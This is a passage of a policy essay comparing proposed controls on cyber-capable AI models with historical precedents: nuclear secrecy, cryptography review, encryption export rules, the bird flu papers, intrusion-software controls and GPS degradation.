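Many technology companies oppose broad restrictions on open models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, the French developer Mistral and others argue in a joint statement (Microsoft, 2026) that open models give users more control over the technology they rely on, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Some of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on. The leading closed-model developers, which would lose customers to open models,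 did not sign the first version.

An American or European open-weight model would avoid much of this dispute. A group of British companies is training one on Isambard-AI, a five-megawatt supercomputer, for release in late 2026. A model trained on a machine that size is unlikely to rival GLM-5.3.

### Shared regional capacity

Small countries can pool their money to share a large computing centre and a staff of model testers, which a country like Estonia could hardly justify alone. A shared facility protects against the same loss of service as a national one would, and pooling gives the members more weight in negotiations with the US government.

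The EU has the largest plan. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion for AI in general, and includes four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. One American cluster, Colossus 2, has about 550,000. Europe would still import the processors, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. So the programme could give Europeans a place to run good models, but they would still depend on American suppliers.

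Countries that share a facility, unlike those with their own, also need to agree in advance who gets to use the computers first. If a large attack hits five members in the same week, all five will want the computers at once.

### Basic security and the case for tolerating dependence

Some of the money might do more good if it went to fixing old flaws, changing default passwords and disconnecting systems that should never have been on the internet. If most intruders get in through these weaknesses, a country can stop them without the world's best model, and losing access to it for 18 days would be only a nuisance.

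The evidence so far mostly supports this view. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to target about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI-run campaigns to date have exploited familiar weaknesses, and the British cyber agency said much the same about the attacks it saw this autumn. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a pound spent on the basic security of critical infrastructure "almost certainly buys more protection today" than a pound spent on training a model.

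Most countries were never going to train a leading model, so that comparison doesn't show whether they should seek assured access. Negotiating a guarantee and storing a copy of GLM-5.3 cost far less than training a model, and a country can do both while it fixes weak passwords. Basic security also can't remove a flaw that nobody has found. If attackers get a model that finds such flaws and defenders lose access to theirs, even a well-run organisation is exposed.

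The argument for tolerating dependence has also weakened since August. GPT-6.2 Astra has since got past the standard defences of AISI's Zero Energy network in every run. Criminals don't have that model, so good basic security should still stop most of them for some time. But open-weight models have been following closed ones by months, so a country that discovers it needs a supply will have little time to arrange one.

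## What earlier controls on dangerous technology suggest

Governments have restricted dangerous technology before, but an earlier case makes a similar outcome likely for controls on cyber-capable models only if the two cases share the features that explain how the earlier one ended. Anyone arguing from precedent has to name those features and show that they mattered, because people who expect the controls to succeed and people who expect them to fail can usually each find an earlier case that seems to support them.

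Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States restricted its export for decades, then largely lifted the restrictions in 2000. If officials lifted them because anyone could copy the software for free, controls on open-weight models will probably work poorly too, since anyone can download those models. But this history is a poor guide to Mythos 5, because its users send it questions and never receive a copy of the model.

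Five features seem most likely to decide how a control turns out: who holds the technology, how easily others can copy it, whether attackers and defenders need the same tool, whether anyone can detect its use, and whether rivals already have it. Six cases can't establish a general rule, and these six are well known partly because people fought over them. Controls that worked without dispute are easier to overlook.

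### Nuclear secrecy

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the US government ownership of the material for atomic bombs. It also created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, covering the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. Information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Lawyers therefore call it "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked or stolen the information. Congress kept the rule in 1954, when it opened nuclear power to licensed private companies.

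In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had used unclassified sources and interviews to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, he saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, and feared that a wrong decision could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

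The magazine had to withhold its article for six months and 19 days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Other people then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, think the government would almost certainly have lost. They may be right, but the only judge to decide the question sided with the government.

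Secrecy did not delay a determined state for long. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American one. No private group is known to have built one, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. Morland's readers knew more about hydrogen bombs but were no closer to having one, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model has the working product. The closest thing to uranium in AI is the computing power needed to train a leading model. It is also expensive and hard to hide, but nobody needs that much of it once the model exists.

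The 1946 Act also stopped Americans from sharing weapons information with Britain, an ally whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and the two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958.

### The NSA's review of cryptography papers

By the mid-1970s, university researchers were inventing codes that the NSA might not be able to break. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that its coming conference might violate arms export law. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, said Meyer had acted on his own. At the conference, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers for them because a university lawyer thought Stanford could more easily justify paying to defend a professor than a student (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Hellman had already asked the NSA's staff which topics to avoid, but they would not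 tell him. AI developers likewise cannot see the classified US threshold, though they can ask about a particular model.

Inman wanted a law to restrict such research but could not get one through Congress. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms export rules could not constitutionally stop private researchers from publishing their ideas, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984). So Inman asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to convene a study group. In 1981 the group proposed a trial of voluntary review.

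*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the NSA's voluntary review of research papers worked. Authors sent a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA returned it promptly and explained, as far as it could, any cuts or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even if the appeal failed, neither the author nor the journal had to comply. These terms were public and included a way to settle disputes. The terms of the White House's August 2026 testing framework are not public, and the order behind it provides no way to settle disputes over trusted partners.

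One member of the study group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory. The Patent Office had once ordered him to keep one of his own inventions secret. He had some reason for his fear, since Pierce reports that the NSA threatened to enforce restrictive laws when many researchers did not take part. Jeffrey Kessler made a milder version of the same threat in July, when he told Congress that AI companies now knew what tools his bureau had.

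Accounts of the results conflict. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein writes that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome in both cases. Pierce calls the scheme a failure and, quoting the journalist James Bamford, says researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That seems too harsh, since 46 papers in a year or two was a large share for a field that published fewer than 100 a year.

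The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper could get past it, because authors sent their work to journals before the agency had finished reviewing it. It had already missed one breakthrough at the funding stage. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the agency approved a grant because the proposal was too general to reveal the threat, and that Ron Rivest then used the grant to develop RSA, which went on to secure most encrypted internet traffic. AI developers can't fully predict what a new model will be able to do, so a review of their plans could also miss a dangerous capability.

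The scheme lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as commercial uses of encryption multiplied. He later said that the harm was smaller than he had feared, because few people outside governments used strong encryption at first. With hindsight, he would have asked how soon researchers could make the new codes available to protect companies' information.

Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, the NSA understood their work, and few papers caused problems. CAISI and AISI also deal with a handful of developers and have staff who understand the models. But problems are more common with AI models, because almost every leading model is better at hacking than the one before. Companies will accept a review that rarely delays them, but the current review delayed GPT-5.6 in June.

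### Export controls on encryption

The US government couldn't stop Americans from publishing encryption methods, but it could stop companies from selling encryption abroad. The State Department treated encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence that named the actual customer. Companies that sold through shops and resellers often didn't know who their customers were. Diffie and Landau add that officials could refuse a licence even if the customer would buy the same product elsewhere.

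The Commerce Department, which handled goods with both civilian and military uses, considered whether foreign suppliers would provide the goods it restricted. In June 2026, the department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing such an assessment, although Anthropic said a Chinese model could find the same flaws.

The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and building a secure version for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else was expensive. Many sold the weaker version at home too. From 1992 they could get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys. A personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each added bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same machine more than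 5,000 years.

Some software still supported those weak keys after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using these "export-grade" keys, which by then took only hours to break.

Diffie and Landau give several reasons why the government changed course. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption. Foreign companies were willing to sell it, and European governments were loosening their own rules. Programmers around the world were writing open-source software together, so officials often had no single company to regulate. Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP used keys far longer than the rules allowed. A grand jury investigated him for more than a year and dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, and the government did not try to stop it. The armed forces also wanted to buy commercial products,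 which the export rules had made less secure.

A January 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), let companies sell encryption of any strength to individuals and businesses abroad. Most products still needed a technical review first, many sales to foreign governments needed a licence, and seven states, including Iran and North Korea, remained off limits. But if a company had filed a complete request and heard nothing from officials for 30 days, it could ship to customers outside government.

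Woodward and Rogoyski write that the encryption controls failed. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, think they worked for 40 of their 50 years. The two pairs of writers judge the controls by different results. The controls did not stop determined people from getting strong encryption, but for a long time they kept it out of the products most people used. That was enough for the NSA, which had to decide in a fraction of a second whether to keep a message. It could easily pick out encrypted messages while they were rare, but large numbers of them, even weakly encrypted, would have overwhelmed its storage.

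Controls on cyber-capable models can't tolerate leaks as easily as controls on encryption could. The NSA could still read most of the world's messages after a few thousand people had installed PGP. If a few criminal groups obtain a model like Mythos 5 without safeguards, they can attack hospitals even if nobody else has it.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The US government had helped pay for both projects.

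In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to publish the results without the details that would let others repeat the experiments, but it could not compel them to. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, and the pause lasted a year. Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, and nobody had a workable system for giving the missing details only to people who needed them.

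The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers and new information. It backed publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. The Dutch government, which had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, granted one in April. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

By then the research was finished, two teams had succeeded independently, and reviewers had already read the manuscripts. The American government put more effort into controlling the research it funded. In March 2012 it told agencies to review the risky research they funded on 15 germs and toxins, and from 2014 to 2017 it paused new funding for some experiments like these. It can't control the leading AI developers this way because they don't depend on research grants.

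AI companies have the system that the flu scientists lacked. Anthropic can give Mythos 5 to a power company, record how the company uses it and later withdraw access, whereas a journal can't take back a paper once someone has read it. The flu dispute is therefore more relevant to open-weight releases than to Project Glasswing.

### Controls on intrusion software

The closest precedent in subject matter comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on a list of weapons and sensitive goods to control. Each country writes its own rules. In 2013 the group added tools for breaking into computers to the list, after companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

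According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the controls covered the technology for developing "intrusion software" and the systems that deliver and command it, but not the software itself. Despite the drafters' care, that technology included knowledge that defenders exchange every day. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's product and explains to its engineers how to exploit it, so that they can fix it. The researcher might need a licence, because the explanation could also help somebody to develop intrusion software.

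When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, it received almost 300 comments. Many said the rule was too broad, would burden legitimate work with licences and could cripple security research. Over a hundred members of Congress asked the White House to intervene, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. BIS never put that version into force, so American researchers were mostly predicting harm. Japan's version did cause some harm. Its legal complications led HP, which then ran the Zero Day Initiative, to pull out of a 2015 hacking contest in Tokyo.

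The US government set out to get the controls deleted but won only limited changes, as the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update* explains. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries narrowed the controls to tools with a command-and-control function. They exempted ordinary software updates and technology shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack.

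The American rule of 2021 adopted those changes and added a general permission to export the tools to most countries. The permission doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a computer without its owner's consent. It also excludes some customers, including some foreign governments.

Revising the controls took four years and putting them into American law took another four, but the resulting rule is a workable way to separate attackers from defenders who use the same tools. Its restrictions depend on who gets the tool and what they will do with it. The June order against Anthropic, which the same bureau enforced, made no distinction on either basis.

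### GPS and the price of dependence

The US military built the Global Positioning System and let civilians use it for free. Under a policy called Selective Availability, it added errors to the civilian signal so that enemies could not use it for precise targeting. Civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres, while military ones got the full signal.

The US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that removed most of the errors near the coast. The military switched the errors off during the 1991 Gulf War because many American troops were using civilian receivers. In May 2000 President Bill Clinton ended the policy, saying that civilians could now find their position up to ten times more accurately (Clinton, 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). Lopez reported at the time that the Defense Department was still allowed to degrade the signal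 in particular regions. In 2007 the government decided to build its next satellites without the feature, according to its own account, *Selective Availability*.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of losing GPS led other governments to build their own satellite navigation systems. The European system Galileo, the Chinese system BeiDou and the restored Russian system GLONASS together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to duplicate AI systems in the same way, because a state's allies can never fully trust its assurances.

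Russia and China are weak evidence for this, because both would have wanted military navigation that Washington didn't control, however well Washington treated civilian users. The Soviet Union had launched its first GLONASS satellite in 1982. Galileo is much better evidence. European governments approved its development in 2002, two years after the Americans had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. They also wanted contracts for their own industry, but Clinton's decision to stop the degradation clearly had not reassured them.

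AI users have more to fear than GPS users did in one way, because an AI developer can close a single customer's account and can see what the customer was doing with it. A GPS satellite broadcasts to everyone below it, so the United States could hardly have cut off one French shipping company. Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, didn't offer its first services until December 2016, which is discouraging for a country that wants to build its own leading model. But a country unhappy with American AI can switch to a Chinese open-weight model much sooner.

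### How the cases compare

The table applies the five features to each case as it stood when the control was in use.

| Technology | Who held it | How easily others could copy it | Same tool for attack and defence? | Could anyone detect its use? | Did rivals have it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Governments | Design spread; bomb material stayed scarce | No | Tests and large plants, usually | Soviet Union from 1949 | States kept the bombs but not all the secrets |
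| Cryptography papers | Universities | Very easily after publication | Mostly defensive | Rarely | Some foreign researchers | Review lasted about a decade |
| Encryption products | Companies, then also volunteers | Very easily as software | Mostly defensive | Yes, but not always who used it | Yes, by the 1990s | Large relaxation in 2000 |
| Altered bird flu | Two university teams | With skill and a good laboratory | Partly | Perhaps only after an outbreak | Unclear | Full publication, then tighter funding rules |
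| Intrusion software | Security companies and hackers | Easily | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Exemptions for defenders |
| GPS | US military | Only by launching satellites | Yes | No | Russia, in part | Full civilian signal; rival systems |
| Cyber-capable models | A few private companies | Hard to train; free to copy if open-weight | Yes | By the developer, but not on downloaded copies | Chinese developers, months behind | Undecided |

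No earlier case matches leading AI models on every feature. Intrusion software comes closest in the overlap between attack and defence, but it didn't take billions of dollars to make. Nuclear weapons are also very expensive to produce, but civilian organisations such as hospitals don't need them to defend themselves. Encryption is the most popular comparison but the most misleading on attack and defence, because it mainly protects people, whereas a cyber-capable model can be used either to protect a hospital's systems or to break into them. The wide release of strong encryption therefore made most users safer, even though it also protected criminals from the police.

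A closed model is also easier to control than any of the software in the table, because its developer can switch it off. The comparison with encryption becomes much stronger when a similar model is open-weight, like GLM-5.3.

### Whether software controls always fail

The cases suggest that controls on software can sometimes work. Export rules kept strong encryption out of most products through much of the 1990s, when software was already easy to copy. A narrower version of the rules remained in force after the reform of 2000, and the revised controls on intrusion tools took effect in the United States in 2022.

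These controls lasted partly because they had modest aims. Officials wanted to affect what large companies sold and to whom, and large companies obey the law. None of the six is a good example of a control that kept useful software away from determined criminals for long. A rule for Anthropic or OpenAI could work as the encryption rules did, by shaping what established companies offer. It could not keep the capability from criminals once somebody had published a similar model.

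Woodward and Rogoyski add that people also carry knowledge across borders, so experts who move abroad will weaken any control over time. This is plausible, but it would happen slowly compared with a developer in China releasing a new set of parameters.

### Whether the state always takes over

The atomic bomb is a limited precedent for governments taking charge of powerful AI, because the US government built the bomb itself and never had to take one from a private owner. When Congress let private companies into the nuclear industry in 1954, it allowed them to own reactors but not weapons.

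In the early 1970s, encryption belonged almost entirely to governments, but by 2000 anyone with a computer could use it. Universities still study dangerous flu viruses, under conditions set by their funders. Private companies still make intrusion tools but need licences to sell them to some customers. The US government still runs GPS but now gives civilians the accurate signal it used to withhold.

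If "state control" means that a government makes some rules, the claim is true of all six cases and predicts very little. If it means ownership or a monopoly, the claim fits only nuclear weapons well. The government's behaviour in 2026 looks more like licensing intrusion tools than building nuclear weapons, because in June it decided who could use Mythos 5 but did not own or run the model.

### What still applies

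The clearest lesson is to exempt defenders when writing a rule, not after they complain. The Wassenaar countries took four years to do this, and Howard Lutnick took two weeks to exempt selected American organisations from the order on Mythos 5. Earlier rules also offered precedents for how to treat Anthropic's foreign staff. The encryption rule of 2000 let American companies share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a technical review. The 2021 rule on intrusion tools is also more lenient about sharing with foreigners inside the country, unless they act for certain governments. The Commerce Department could have included either provision in its first letter to Anthropic.

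Companies also cooperate better when they know exactly what the government wants. Pierce compares several older schemes for voluntary censorship. American newspapers largely complied with the Second World War scheme, which listed narrow types of military information that could help the enemy. A 1954 scheme had little effect. It asked businesses not to send unclassified "strategic" data abroad, which was a much vaguer category. War probably explains part of the difference, but the First World War scheme largely failed too. The government can keep its hacking benchmark secret and still publish what it expects of a company whose model passes the threshold.

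Courts are unlikely to settle how far these powers go, because disputes over them tend to end before the courts can give a lasting answer. In 1979 the government dropped its case against The Progressive before the appeals court ruled. In the 1990s a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish encryption code online. He won twice, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the courts declared it moot after the rules changed. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable 5 ended in much the same way in 2026. Congress would have to write the limits, as it did for nuclear secrets in 1946.

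Woodward and Rogoyski's third precedent is COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls from 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Diffie and Landau explain that such controls work far better when allies act together, because a buyer refused by one country can't go to the next. COCOM could do this because its members made most of the advanced equipment that the Soviet bloc wanted to buy. That solution is out of reach for AI because the leading models come from two rival countries, the United States and China. Even if Washington got every ally to agree to control cyber-capable models, a buyer could still download one from China.
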